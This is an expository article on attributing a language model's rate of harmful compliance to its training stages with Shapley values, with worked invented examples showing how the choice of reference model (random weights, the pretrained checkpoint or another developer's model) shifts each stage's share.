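# Choosing the reference model when crediting training stages with Shapley values

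## Training stages as players, and the model with no stages

Developers build a large language model in stages. They start from a network with random weights, train it on a very large body of text, and then train it further on smaller, more selective data until it follows instructions and refuses some requests. When the finished model does something notable, people want to know which stage the behaviour came from. One way to answer is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, with training stages in place of people. The rule requires a score for every combination of stages, including the one with no stages. That last score has to come from some model, and the choice of model can change how much credit or blame each stage receives.

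### How developers build a model

A training stage is a distinct phase of building a model, with its own data and usually its own training objective. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across web pages, code, books and papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole process for six open models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens, "starting from initialization". Mid-training then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. Frontier models now generally include mid-training, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), although developers have published little about how they build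 this stage.

Everything after that is called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good answers. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training reinforces those that scored well. Safety tuning trains it to refuse harmful requests. Each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous stage produced.

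The boundaries between training stages are partly a matter of convention. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, counts as a stage each identifiable step that makes "a substantive change to the model". Its guidance, which *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces, allows for differences in developers' terms and stage boundaries. The largest K2-Horizon model is hard to divide into stages. Its developers trained five separate reinforcement-learning specialists from one mid-training checkpoint, merged their weights, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. An analyst could count the specialists as one stage or as five, and that choice will generally change the shares of the other stages.

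### What it means to hold a stage responsible

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a training stage's effect counterfactually, by how the model would behave if that stage had not happened. The difficulty is that this depends on which other stages did happen.

Some measured numbers make this concrete. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 436 harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. An automated judge marked 39.0% of the pretrained model's answers as unsafe. After supervised fine-tuning on instructions the figure was 3.0%, after preference optimisation 5.3%, and after reinforcement learning 3.9%. The easy way to assign responsibility is to read off the steps: fine-tuning −36.0 points, preference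 optimisation +2.3, reinforcement learning −1.4. The steps add up to the whole change of −35.1. (Part of the first step may come from the format of the prompts, since the pretrained model received plain text to continue and the later checkpoints received chat messages.)

But each step measures a stage's effect only after the stages that came before it. Reinforcement learning removed 1.4 points from a rate that was already down to 5.3%, whereas the pretrained model's rate was 39.0%. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who developed the model, also ran reinforcement learning directly on the pretrained checkpoint in *Olmo 3*, and Latif and colleagues tested the results. The version trained on precise instruction following gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of requests, and the version trained for general chat to 55.7%. So reinforcement learning on its own changed the rate by anywhere from −28.7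 to +16.7 points. These runs used different data from the reinforcement learning in the main sequence, so neither figure can stand in for the effect that stage would have had on the pretrained model. But they make it hard to believe that −1.4 points is the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with this dependence by averaging over all possible groups. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a firm whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees are the players. Any group of them that might come to work is a coalition, and the profit on a day when exactly that group works is the coalition's payoff. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of the others.

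For a language model, the players are training stages. A coalition is a set of stages that the developer applies, leaving out the others. The payoff, written *v*, is a score for the resulting model, such as its accuracy on a test or its attack success rate, which *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) defines as the share of harmful prompts that a model answers with unsafe compliance. The payoff also depends on the judge used to score the model. When Latif and colleagues scored the Olmo checkpoints with SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rate fell 31.3 points, from 55.4% for the pretrained model to 24.1% for the final one, compared with a fall of 35.1 points under the first judge.

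Write *N* for the set of all stages, *n* for their number, and *T* for a coalition that does not contain stage *i*. The Shapley value of stage *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what stage *i* adds to coalition *T*. The fraction in front is a weight, and *Compositional RL* (2026) gives a short derivation of it. If the stages join one at a time, there are *n*! possible orders. In some of them, the stages that come before stage *i* are exactly the members of *T*. Those stages can be arranged in |*T*|! ways, and the stages after *i* in (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! ways. The weight is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *T* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives a stage's average effect over all joining orders, which Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical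 Economics*, calls a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Shapley values average over orders rather than simply over coalitions so that every coalition size gets equal weight. Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Feature Attribution*, lecture notes from a Harvard course, point out that under random orders the number of players already present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n* − 1. With many players, a plain average over coalitions would put nearly all its weight on middle-sized groups and very little on the empty coalition. Under the Shapley weights, a stage's contribution to the empty coalition always has weight 1/*n*.

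The joining orders are part of the Shapley calculation, not training schedules. The coalition of instruction tuning and safety tuning has a single payoff, which is the payoff of a model trained with those two stages in their usual sequence, regardless of which one "joined" first.

The usual argument for the formula is that it is the only rule with the following four properties. The shares add up to the value that the full coalition creates. Two players with identical effects on every coalition get equal shares. A player that never changes the payoff gets nothing. Shares combine linearly, so if the payoff is the average of two benchmark scores, each stage's share is the average of its shares on the two benchmarks.

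The first of these properties goes by the name of efficiency, and for training stages it reads

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

In any joining order, each stage's contribution is the payoff after it joins minus the payoff before. The first contribution starts from *v*(∅), the payoff of the empty coalition, and the last ends at *v*(*N*), the payoff with all stages. When the contributions are added, the payoffs in between cancel, leaving *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). This total is the same for every order, so the stages' average contributions also sum to it.

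Most textbook statements of the property do not contain *v*(∅). Acharya and de Raaij assume that it is zero, which lets them drop it in the last line of their proof. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* includes the same condition in its definition of a game. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) counts only non-empty sets of players as coalitions, so *v*(∅) does not appear. Setting *v*(∅) to zero is reasonable for a firm, because there is no profit to share if nobody comes to work.

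A language model has no equivalent of the empty office. Removing every stage on the list still leaves some set of weights, which produce text that gets a score. Chen and colleagues similarly point out, about the better-known use of Shapley values to explain a single prediction by its inputs, that a machine learning model is not a coalitional game until somebody defines what it means for a player to be absent. Some work that scores trained models does keep a term for the payoff with no players. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), the players are preference datasets, the payoff is the behaviour of the model trained on them, and the shares add up to the payoff of all the datasets minus the payoff of none.

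### An example with invented numbers

The following game has three stages: pretraining (P), instruction tuning (I) and safety tuning (S). The payoff is the share of harmful requests that the model answers usefully, so a high payoff is bad. The model with no stages is a randomly initialised network. The eight payoffs are invented to keep the arithmetic short and give each stage a recognisable effect.

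| Stages applied | What the model is like | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | an untrained network that emits random tokens | 0 |
| P | knows a great deal, answers requests erratically | 0.30 |
| I | instruction tuning on random weights, no usable knowledge | 0 |
| S | safety tuning on random weights, likewise | 0 |
| P, I | capable and obliging | 0.80 |
| P, S | capable, erratic, mostly declines | 0.10 |
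| I, S | both kinds of tuning on random weights | 0 |
| P, I, S | the model the developer releases | 0.05 |

Three stages can join in six orders. For each order, the table below gives the change in payoff when each stage joins.

| Joining order | P adds | I adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, I, S | +0.30 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| P, S, I | +0.30 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| I, P, S | +0.80 | 0 | −0.75 |
| I, S, P | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
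| S, P, I | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| S, I, P | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+0.267** | **+0.067** | **−0.283** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. With three stages, the weight is 1/3 when *T* is empty or holds both other stages, and 1/6 when it holds one. For pretraining:

$$\phi_P=\tfrac13(0.30-0)+\tfrac16(0.80-0)+\tfrac16(0.10-0)+\tfrac13(0.05-0)\approx 0.267.$$

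The three shares add up to +0.05, which is *v*(P, I, S) minus *v*(∅), as efficiency requires.

Safety tuning has a Shapley value of −0.283, and the negative sign is good because the payoff counts harmful answers. In the order a developer would actually run the stages, safety tuning lowers the payoff by 0.75, from 0.80 to 0.05. The Shapley value is closer to zero because it averages over all six orders, and in three of them safety tuning comes before pretraining. Its contribution in those three is zero, since a network without pretraining can't give harmful help in the first place. These zeros result from the decision to start from random weights.

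Instruction tuning adds 0.50 to the payoff in the real training order, but only 0.067 on average across all possible orders. It adds nothing without pretraining, and it lowers the payoff from 0.10 to 0.05 when it comes after both pretraining and safety tuning. Pretraining gets most of the blame for the payoff.

In games between people, theorists often want the payoffs to be superadditive, meaning that two separate groups do at least as well together as apart. Otherwise the groups have no reason to join forces. The invented game is far from superadditive, since P and I together have a payoff of 0.80 and S alone has 0, but all three together have 0.05. The Shapley values can still be calculated, because neither the formula nor the efficiency property depends on superadditivity.

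The zeros in the payoff table are also questionable. They rest on the assumption that a network with little or no training produces nothing useful, so they don't indicate caution. Latif and colleagues saw a similar problem when they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1.6, SORRY-Bench's judge scored one Olmo checkpoint at zero, which they attributed to degenerate output rather than safer behaviour. Their other judge still recorded a raised unsafe rate at that setting. Anyone scoring an untrained network for harmfulness should expect the same problem, and should probably measure the score instead of assuming it is zero.

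### Coalitions that nobody has trained

A developer normally runs each stage once, in one order. In the invented game, that produces a model trained with P, then one with P and I, then one with all three stages. These models and the untrained network are four of the eight coalitions. The other four (I alone, S alone, I with S, and P with S) are hypothetical unless somebody trains them for the purpose.

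The gap widens quickly as the number of stages increases. AMD's Instella-MoE is about as open as models get. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists a public checkpoint for each of six stages: pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Six stages make 64 coalitions, but the public checkpoints and the initial network cover only seven.

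Training the missing models would take less compute than it might seem, at least for a game with few stages. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining, mid-training and long-context work for their 32-billion-parameter model, compared with about 9 days of post-training, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Pretraining comes first, so every coalition that includes it can start from the same saved checkpoint. In the three-stage game, the four missing models need four extra tuning runs and no second round of pretraining. Three of those runs would apply instruction or safety tuning to a network with random weights, which no developer has a practical reason to do.

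*ShapleyLaw* (2026) uses the languages in a pretraining corpus as the players, rather than training stages, so every coalition changes the pretraining. An exact answer for *K* languages takes 2<sup>*K*</sup> − 1 complete pretraining runs, because the empty coalition needs a score but no training. The method therefore approximates the shares from a single run. The full calculation is possible on a small enough scale. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) split a set of arithmetic exercises into eight groups and trained a model on all 256 coalitions, using three random seeds for each.

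### Three candidates for the reference model

The reference model is the model whose score an analyst uses for the empty coalition. The first candidate is random initialisation, the untrained network from which pretraining began. The second is the base model, a pretrained checkpoint saved after next-token training and before any instruction or safety tuning. The third is another developer's model, whose training history the analyst may know little about.

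Which reference models an analyst can use depends partly on access. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent references more often, which requires base models for comparison. Its main tests use open-weight models because the public can't access the base versions of models offered only through a company's interface.

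## How a change of reference model changes each stage's share

In the invented game of pretraining (P), instruction tuning (I) and safety tuning (S), the empty coalition was a network with random weights and a payoff of 0. Suppose the analyst instead compares the deployed model with another developer's model, which has weak safeguards and answers 90% of harmful requests usefully, for a payoff of 0.90. The deployed model's payoff is 0.05, so the stages' shares now sum to −0.85 instead of +0.05. How the extra −0.90 is divided among the stages depends on how the analyst uses the other model.

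The easiest way to change the reference model is score substitution, in which the analyst writes the new model's score into the empty coalition's row of the payoff table and leaves the other seven payoffs alone. In a change of starting model, the analyst runs every coalition again from different initial weights. In stage replacement, the reference model stands in for a stage only in the coalitions where that stage is absent, so the full coalition is still the deployed model. All three methods apply the same Shapley formula to different payoffs. The new payoffs are invented, like the old ones, but the rules for how the shares change follow from the formula and hold for any payoffs.

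### Changing only the empty coalition's score

In the Shapley formula for stage *i*, *v*(∅) appears once, in the term where *i* joins the empty coalition. It has a weight of 1/*n* and a minus sign. If the analyst raises *v*(∅) by *d* and changes nothing else, each share becomes

$$\phi_i^{\text{new}}=\phi_i-\frac{d}{n}.$$

Here *d* is 0.90 and *n* is 3, so every share falls by 0.30. Pretraining goes from +0.267 to −0.033, instruction tuning from +0.067 to −0.233, and safety tuning from −0.283 to −0.583. The new shares add up to −0.85, as they should.

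The size of the shift depends only on the new score and the number of stages, so it is the same for every stage. Pretraining's share therefore stays 0.20 above instruction tuning's at any reference score, and the ranking of the stages never changes. A positive share can, however, turn negative. This happens once *d* exceeds *n* times that share, which means above a reference score of 0.20 for instruction tuning and 0.80 for pretraining. Safety tuning's share is negative at every possible reference score, because a payoff can't be lower than zero.

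Adding the same constant to all eight payoffs does not change the shares. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* that each term of the formula subtracts one payoff from another, so the constant cancels. If a judge scored every model 0.05 too high, the shares would stay the same, but if it overrated only the reference model by 0.05, each share would fall by about 0.017.

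Research on the value of training data already contains an example of the *d*/*n* rule, though not under that name. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) studies classifiers that label a new example by a vote of the *K* most similar training examples. The players are the *N* training examples. An earlier method gave the classifier with no training data a payoff of zero. Wang and Jia give it 1/*C*, the accuracy of a random guess among *C* classes. They also correct the payoffs of other coalitions with fewer than *K* examples, so in general the baseline is not the only reason their values differ from the earlier ones. But when *K* is 1, only the empty coalition has fewer than *K* examples, so the old and new values differ by exactly 1/(*CN*) for every training example. This is *d*/*n* with *d* = 1/*C* and *n* = *N*.

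The reference score matters much more in a game with few players, because that correction is divided among them. With ten classes and a thousand examples, it is 0.0001 per example, which is barely noticeable. Divided among three training stages, the same correction would be 0.033 per stage, half of instruction tuning's original share.

Score substitution can credit a stage that does nothing with improving safety, and adding such a stage can change the sign of another stage's share. Suppose the developer lists a fourth stage that converts the checkpoint to another file format. In the original game, this stage gets zero and the other shares stay the same. After score substitution, file conversion alone still has a payoff of 0, because it produces a random network in a new format, but the empty coalition has a payoff of 0.90. File conversion therefore appears to remove 0.90 of harmful help when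 it joins the empty coalition, and its share is −0.90/4, or −0.225. The other stages' shares now each fall by 0.225 instead of 0.30, which changes pretraining's share from −0.033 to +0.042.

Score substitution replaces the empty coalition's score with that of another developer's model, but instruction tuning alone and safety tuning alone still start from random weights. The payoffs therefore come from two unrelated starting points, which makes it hard to read the new shares as effects of the stages. The method requires one evaluation and is probably best used as a quick check on how easily the sign of a stage's share could flip.

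### Starting every coalition from the pretrained checkpoint

A change of starting model usually means new training runs. The developer's own pretrained checkpoint is an exception, because the original payoff table already contains every model that starts from it. Pretraining is now part of the starting point and stops being a player. That leaves a game between instruction tuning and safety tuning, with payoffs of 0.30 for neither, 0.80 for instruction tuning, 0.10 for safety tuning and 0.05 for both. There are two joining orders, so each contribution has a weight of one half:

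$$\phi_I=\tfrac12(0.80-0.30)+\tfrac12(0.05-0.10)=+0.225,$$

$$\phi_S=\tfrac12(0.10-0.30)+\tfrac12(0.05-0.80)=-0.475.$$

The shares add up to −0.25, the deployed model's 0.05 minus the checkpoint's 0.30.

An analyst could also have used the same checkpoint for score substitution, by writing 0.30 into the empty coalition's row of the three-stage game. Every original share would then fall by 0.10, giving +0.167 for pretraining, −0.033 for instruction tuning and −0.383 for safety tuning. Both calculations have the same reference model and the same total of −0.25, but instruction tuning's share is negative in this one and positive in the other. An analyst who uses the base model as the reference therefore also needs to report how it was used.

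Instruction tuning's share rises to +0.225 for two reasons. First, in the three-stage game it joins before pretraining in half of the orders and adds nothing there. Changing the reference model removes those orders, which by itself would double the share from 0.067 to 0.133. The rest of the increase comes from how often safety tuning joins before instruction tuning, which adds 0.50 without safety tuning and −0.05 with it. Safety tuning has already joined in two of the three remaining orders, but in only one of the two orders in the two-stage game.

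To get a rule for any number of stages, it helps to split the payoffs into interactions. The interaction of a coalition *T*, written *m*(*T*), is the part of its payoff that no smaller set of its stages accounts for. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the payoff of *T* minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets, including the empty one, whose interaction is simply *v*(∅). Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2015), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*, give the equivalent direct formula

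$$m(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R).$$

In the original game, *m*(P) is 0.30. Pretraining and instruction tuning together have a payoff of 0.80, so *m*(P, I) is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Similarly, *m*(P, S) is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. These three values sum to 0.60, and the payoff for all three stages is 0.05, so *m*(P, I, S) is 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. The other interactions are zero.

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the stages in it. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) works out this standard result term by term for three players. Instruction tuning therefore gets half of 0.50 and a third of −0.55, which add up to the 0.067 found earlier.

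Now make pretraining permanent. Take a coalition *T* that contains stage *i* but not P. In the original game, stage *i* receives *m*(*T*)/|*T*| from this coalition, and *m*(*T* ∪ {P})/(|*T*| + 1) from the same coalition with pretraining added. In the new game *T* always has pretraining underneath it, so its payoff is *v*(*T* ∪ {P}). That payoff is the sum of *m*(*R*) + *m*(*R* ∪ {P}) over all subsets *R* of *T*, which means that the new interaction of *T* is *m*(*T*) + *m*(*T* ∪ {P}). Only the |*T*| members of *T* are left to share it. The part that does not involve pretraining goes out exactly as before. For the part that does, stage *i* used to get one share in |*T*| + 1 and now gets one in |*T*|. The gain is

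$$\phi_i^{\text{new}}-\phi_i=\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ P\notin T}}m(T\cup\{P\})\left(\frac{1}{|T|}-\frac{1}{|T|+1}\right)=\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ P\notin T}}\frac{m(T\cup\{P\})}{|T|\,(|T|+1)}.$$

For instruction tuning, we sum over the coalitions {I} and {I, S}. The share changes by 0.50/2 − 0.55/6 = 0.158, rising from 0.067 to 0.225. The share for safety tuning changes by −0.20/2 − 0.55/6 = −0.192, falling from −0.283 to −0.475.

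In this sum, a stage's interaction with pretraining alone has a weight of 1/2, an interaction with pretraining and one other stage has a weight of 1/6, and an interaction with pretraining and two other stages has a weight of 1/12. A stage that has no interactions with pretraining keeps exactly the same share, whereas under the *d*/*n* rule it loses as much as any other stage.

*Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same comparison to define the interaction between two players of any game. It takes one player's Shapley value in a game where the other always participates and subtracts its value in a game where the other never does. In the example, instruction tuning's value is +0.225 when pretraining is always present and zero when pretraining is never present, because every payoff is then zero. Its whole share relative to the pretrained checkpoint is therefore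 an interaction with pretraining. A game that starts from the checkpoint can't show this, because pretraining isn't one of its players.

The analyst could also start every coalition from the other developer's model. The full coalition would then be the deployed model's tuning applied to someone else's weights, which is a different model from the deployed one. Suppose the other model's payoff is 0.90 before tuning, 0.60 after instruction tuning alone, 0.15 after safety tuning alone and 0.05 after both. The shares are −0.200 for instruction tuning and −0.650 for safety tuning, and they add up to −0.85. Adding this total to 0.90 gives the deployed model's payoff of 0.05 only because the example assigns the same payoff to the other model after both stages. If that payoff were 0.20, the shares would add up to −0.70, and the calculation would not account for the deployed model's 0.05.

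The objection does not apply if the developer built the deployed model on the other developer's weights, as a company does when it fine-tunes an open-weight model. The other model is then the true starting point, and the full coalition is the right one.

### Replacing only the absent stages

Stage replacement lets the analyst use another developer's model as the reference and still explain the deployed model. In principle, each absent stage gives way to its counterpart from the reference model. In the example, the other developer's finished model takes the place of pretraining wherever pretraining is absent. When instruction tuning or safety tuning is absent, the developer simply doesn't apply it. (An analyst will rarely have the other developer's tuning data, so applying their tuning to the developer's own checkpoint is usually out of reach.)

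The four coalitions with pretraining keep their payoffs. The other four now start from the other developer's model, as in the last column:

| Tuning applied | On the developer's own checkpoint | On random weights (original game) | On the other developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| I | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| I, S | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Instruction tuning makes the erratic pretrained checkpoint more obliging, but lowers the payoff of the other model, which already complies with nearly everything. One can imagine that the example answers include a few refusals. The three-stage formula gives, for pretraining,

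$$\phi_P=\tfrac13(0.30-0.90)+\tfrac16(0.80-0.60)+\tfrac16(0.10-0.15)+\tfrac13(0.05-0.05)=-0.175.$$

Instruction tuning gets −0.050 and safety tuning −0.625. The total is −0.85, the same as under score substitution, because the empty and full coalitions have the same payoffs in both games. But pretraining now has a lower share than instruction tuning, a change of ranking that score substitution could never produce. Most of the change in shares comes from the payoff of instruction tuning alone, which rises from 0 to 0.60. This adds 0.20 to instruction tuning's share and takes 0.10 off each of the others.

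Pretraining's share also changes meaning, and now measures what the developer gained or lost by tuning its own pretrained checkpoint instead of the other developer's model. The value of −0.175 does not measure the effect of pretraining compared with no pretraining.

Other uses of Shapley values already treat absent players this way. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) attributes a change in a model's performance to changes in the data. The players are the mechanisms that generate the data. Mechanisms in the coalition take their new form, while absent ones keep the form they had in the training data. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) explains single predictions by giving each absent input feature its value from a chosen baseline input. The full coalition is then the input being explained, and the empty coalition is the baseline.

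Stage replacement also gives the file-conversion stage a share of zero. Converting the other developer's model to a new format leaves its payoff at 0.90, so the stage changes nothing in any coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi ran a similar test on a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten input features. Their baseline method gave those seven features shares of zero, while a rival method, which fills in absent features with averages over matching patients, gave them nonzero shares.

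The original game is also a case of stage replacement, with a random network in place of pretraining. So is the two-stage game that starts from the developer's own checkpoint. If that checkpoint replaces pretraining wherever pretraining is absent, pretraining never changes a payoff, so it gets zero and the other two stages get +0.225 and −0.475. Stage replacement can therefore handle all three candidates for the reference model.

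An analyst who can't decide between reference models could average over them, but this can hide large differences between the shares. Herren and colleagues show, for input features, that using several baselines at once gives the average of the shares computed from each. The same holds for stages, because shares combine linearly. Averaging over the random network and the other developer's model would give pretraining +0.046, although its share is +0.267 relative to one and −0.175 relative to the other.

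### The shares side by side

| Reference model | How it enters the game | P | I | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, payoff 0 | original game | +0.267 | +0.067 | −0.283 | +0.05 |
| Own pretrained checkpoint, 0.30 | score substitution | +0.167 | −0.033 | −0.383 | −0.25 |
| Own pretrained checkpoint, 0.30 | change of starting model | not a player | +0.225 | −0.475 | −0.25 |
| Other developer's model, 0.90 | score substitution | −0.033 | −0.233 | −0.583 | −0.85 |
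| Other developer's model, 0.90 | stage replacement | −0.175 | −0.050 | −0.625 | −0.85 |

All five rows use the same deployed model. Safety tuning lowers the rate of harmful help in every row, but the size of its share more than doubles from the first row to the last. Pretraining accounts for most of the increase in harmful help when the reference is a random network, and for a modest decrease when the reference is the other developer's permissive model. Instruction tuning has the least stable share, which is positive in two rows and negative in three. Its sign differs between the two rows for the developer's own checkpoint.

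The Shapley calculation is correct in every row. Each row satisfies the four properties that single out the Shapley value, because those properties fix the shares only after someone has supplied the payoffs. Sundararajan and Najmi raise this problem for explanations of predictions, where different ways of setting up the game give such different answers that they see them as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". For training stages, the analyst has to choose a row based on the question they want to answer.

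### Allowing only the real order of stages

The other developer's score affects the shares of instruction tuning and safety tuning through joining orders that put one of those two stages first. No developer trains a model that way, so an analyst might ask what happens if they exclude the unrealistic orders.

Faigle and Kern introduced a version of the Shapley value for this in 1992, which applies to games under precedence constraints. As Algaba and colleagues describe it, the analyst states which players must come before which others. An order is admissible if it respects these constraints. A coalition is feasible if it includes every member's required predecessors, and only feasible coalitions need a payoff. A player's share is its average contribution over the admissible orders.

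If the three stages must join in the order the developer ran them, only one order is allowed. The feasible coalitions are the empty one, pretraining alone, pretraining with instruction tuning, and all three stages, so the analyst needs only the checkpoints the developer already has. Each stage's share is the change in payoff from running it: +0.30 for pretraining, +0.50 for instruction tuning and −0.75 for safety tuning.

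When the other developer's model replaces the random network as the reference, pretraining's share changes from +0.30 to −0.60, while the other two shares stay at +0.50 and −0.75. Score substitution and stage replacement then give the same result, because the coalitions on which they differ (I alone, S alone, and I with S) are no longer feasible. A game that starts from the developer's own checkpoint also gives those two stages +0.50 and −0.75.

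The same is true of the Olmo 3 scores that Latif and colleagues measured. Under the real training order, each post-training stage's share is the change in score from the previous checkpoint to the next, regardless of the reference model. Pretraining's share is the pretrained model's unsafe rate of 39.0% minus the reference model's. It would be +39.0 points for a reference that scored 0% and −11.0 points for one that scored 50%.

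The *d*/*n* result and the fixed-order result are both cases of a general rule. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the ordinary Shapley value and the Faigle–Kern version as members of one family, in which a player's share is its average contribution over orders drawn from some probability distribution. The empty coalition's payoff enters a stage's contribution only when that stage comes first. So if *v*(∅) rises by *d* and nothing else changes, each stage's share falls by *d* times the probability that the stage comes first. This probability is 1/*n* for every stage when all orders are equally likely. Under the real order, it is 1 for pretraining and 0 for the other stages.

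Between these extremes, an analyst could require pretraining to come first and leave the other two stages free, which allows two orders, or make unrealistic orders unlikely without ruling them out. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, giving an order a lower probability the more it violates the stated priorities. If each pair of stages in the wrong order halves the probability, pretraining comes first with probability 4/7, instruction tuning with 2/7 and safety tuning with 1/7. The table applies each rule to the invented game, before and after raising the empty coalition's payoff from 0 to 0.90.

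| Orders allowed | P | I | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equally likely | +0.267 → −0.033 | +0.067 → −0.233 | −0.283 → −0.583 |
| All six, each wrong pair halves the probability | +0.340 → −0.174 | +0.176 → −0.081 | −0.467 → −0.595 |
| Pretraining first, the others in either order | +0.300 → −0.600 | +0.225, unchanged | −0.475, unchanged |
| Real order only | +0.300 → −0.600 | +0.500, unchanged | −0.750, unchanged |

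In the third row, instruction tuning and safety tuning have the same shares as in the game that starts from the developer's own checkpoint, because both calculations average over the same two orders. Requiring pretraining to come first therefore lets an analyst give it a share without the reference model affecting the tuning stages' shares.

The evaluator is free to choose the penalty in the second row. Lee, Tang and colleagues regard it as a matter of preference that data cannot settle, and they recommend reporting the shares over a range of penalties. For a stage game, this would show how quickly the reference model's influence on the later stages fades as the order becomes stricter.

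Restricting the orders gives up the property that two players with identical effects get equal shares. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, accept this because they want causes to get credit ahead of their effects. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then required age, sex, native country and race to join before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but under the restricted orders it had the largest value of any feature.

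Giving all the credit to the earlier player is less obviously right for training stages. Suppose either of two rounds of safety tuning alone would lower the payoff from 0.80 to 0.05. Under the real order, the earlier round gets −0.75 and the later one gets nothing. Equal treatment would give each round −0.375, which seems to better describe two safeguards that back each other up.

The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the first stage. Changing the reference model changes only pretraining's share if the analyst lists pretraining and mid-training separately, but it changes their combined share if the analyst merges them.

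The interactions still count in a single order, where each goes entirely to the last of its members to join, as *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) explains. Instruction tuning gets the whole +0.50 that it shares with pretraining, where the ordinary Shapley value gives it half. Safety tuning gets all of the −0.20 and −0.55 interactions, for a total of −0.75. Much of that total therefore comes from undoing what instruction tuning had just done. If the developer had run safety tuning before instruction tuning and still ended with a model that scored 0.05, safety tuning's share would have been −0.20 and instruction tuning's −0.05.

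## Stages that add a fixed change and stages that overwrite the starting model

How much a stage's share changes with the reference model depends on what the stage does to the model it starts from. Some stages add roughly the same amount to a score wherever they start, so their share hardly depends on the reference. Others bring the score to roughly the same value wherever they start, so both the size and the sign of their share depend on the reference.

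### The arithmetic of the two cases

Suppose an analyst runs every coalition from the reference model, whose payoff is *r*. If each stage *j* always adds *a<sub>j</sub>*, a coalition's payoff is *r* plus the amounts its stages add. Stage *i* adds *a<sub>i</sub>* to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is *a<sub>i</sub>*, whatever the value of *r*. Stage replacement gives the tuning stages the same shares and gives pretraining the whole difference between the developer's checkpoint and the reference model. Score substitution still subtracts *d*/*n* from every share.

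An overwriting stage ends at the same payoff *e* whatever model it starts from. If it is the only player, its share is *e* − *r*, which is positive when the reference model's payoff *r* is below *e* and negative when it is above. If there are several stages and they all overwrite, a coalition's payoff is the end point of its last stage, so changing the starting model affects only the empty coalition. Rerunning every coalition from the new model therefore gives the same shares as score substitution.

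Real games probably mix the two kinds. Suppose instruction tuning adds *a*, and safety tuning, which runs after it, overwrites the payoff with *s*. The four payoffs are *r* for neither stage, *r* + *a* for instruction tuning, *s* for safety tuning and *s* for both. The shares are

$$\phi_I=\frac{a}{2},\qquad \phi_S=s-r-\frac{a}{2}.$$

With *a* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.05, instruction tuning gets +0.10 for any reference. Safety tuning overwrites the starting model, so its credit falls by the same amount as the reference's payoff rises, from −0.35 at a payoff of 0.30 to −0.75 at a payoff of 0.70.

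Many stages will fall between these extremes. One can check where a stage falls by running it from two different starting models and dividing the gap between their scores after the stage by the gap before it. The ratio is 1 for a fixed change and 0 for complete overwriting. The ratio can depend on the payoff, because a stage can add a fixed amount to a model's log-probabilities without adding a fixed amount to its accuracy.

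### Preference optimisation as a fixed change

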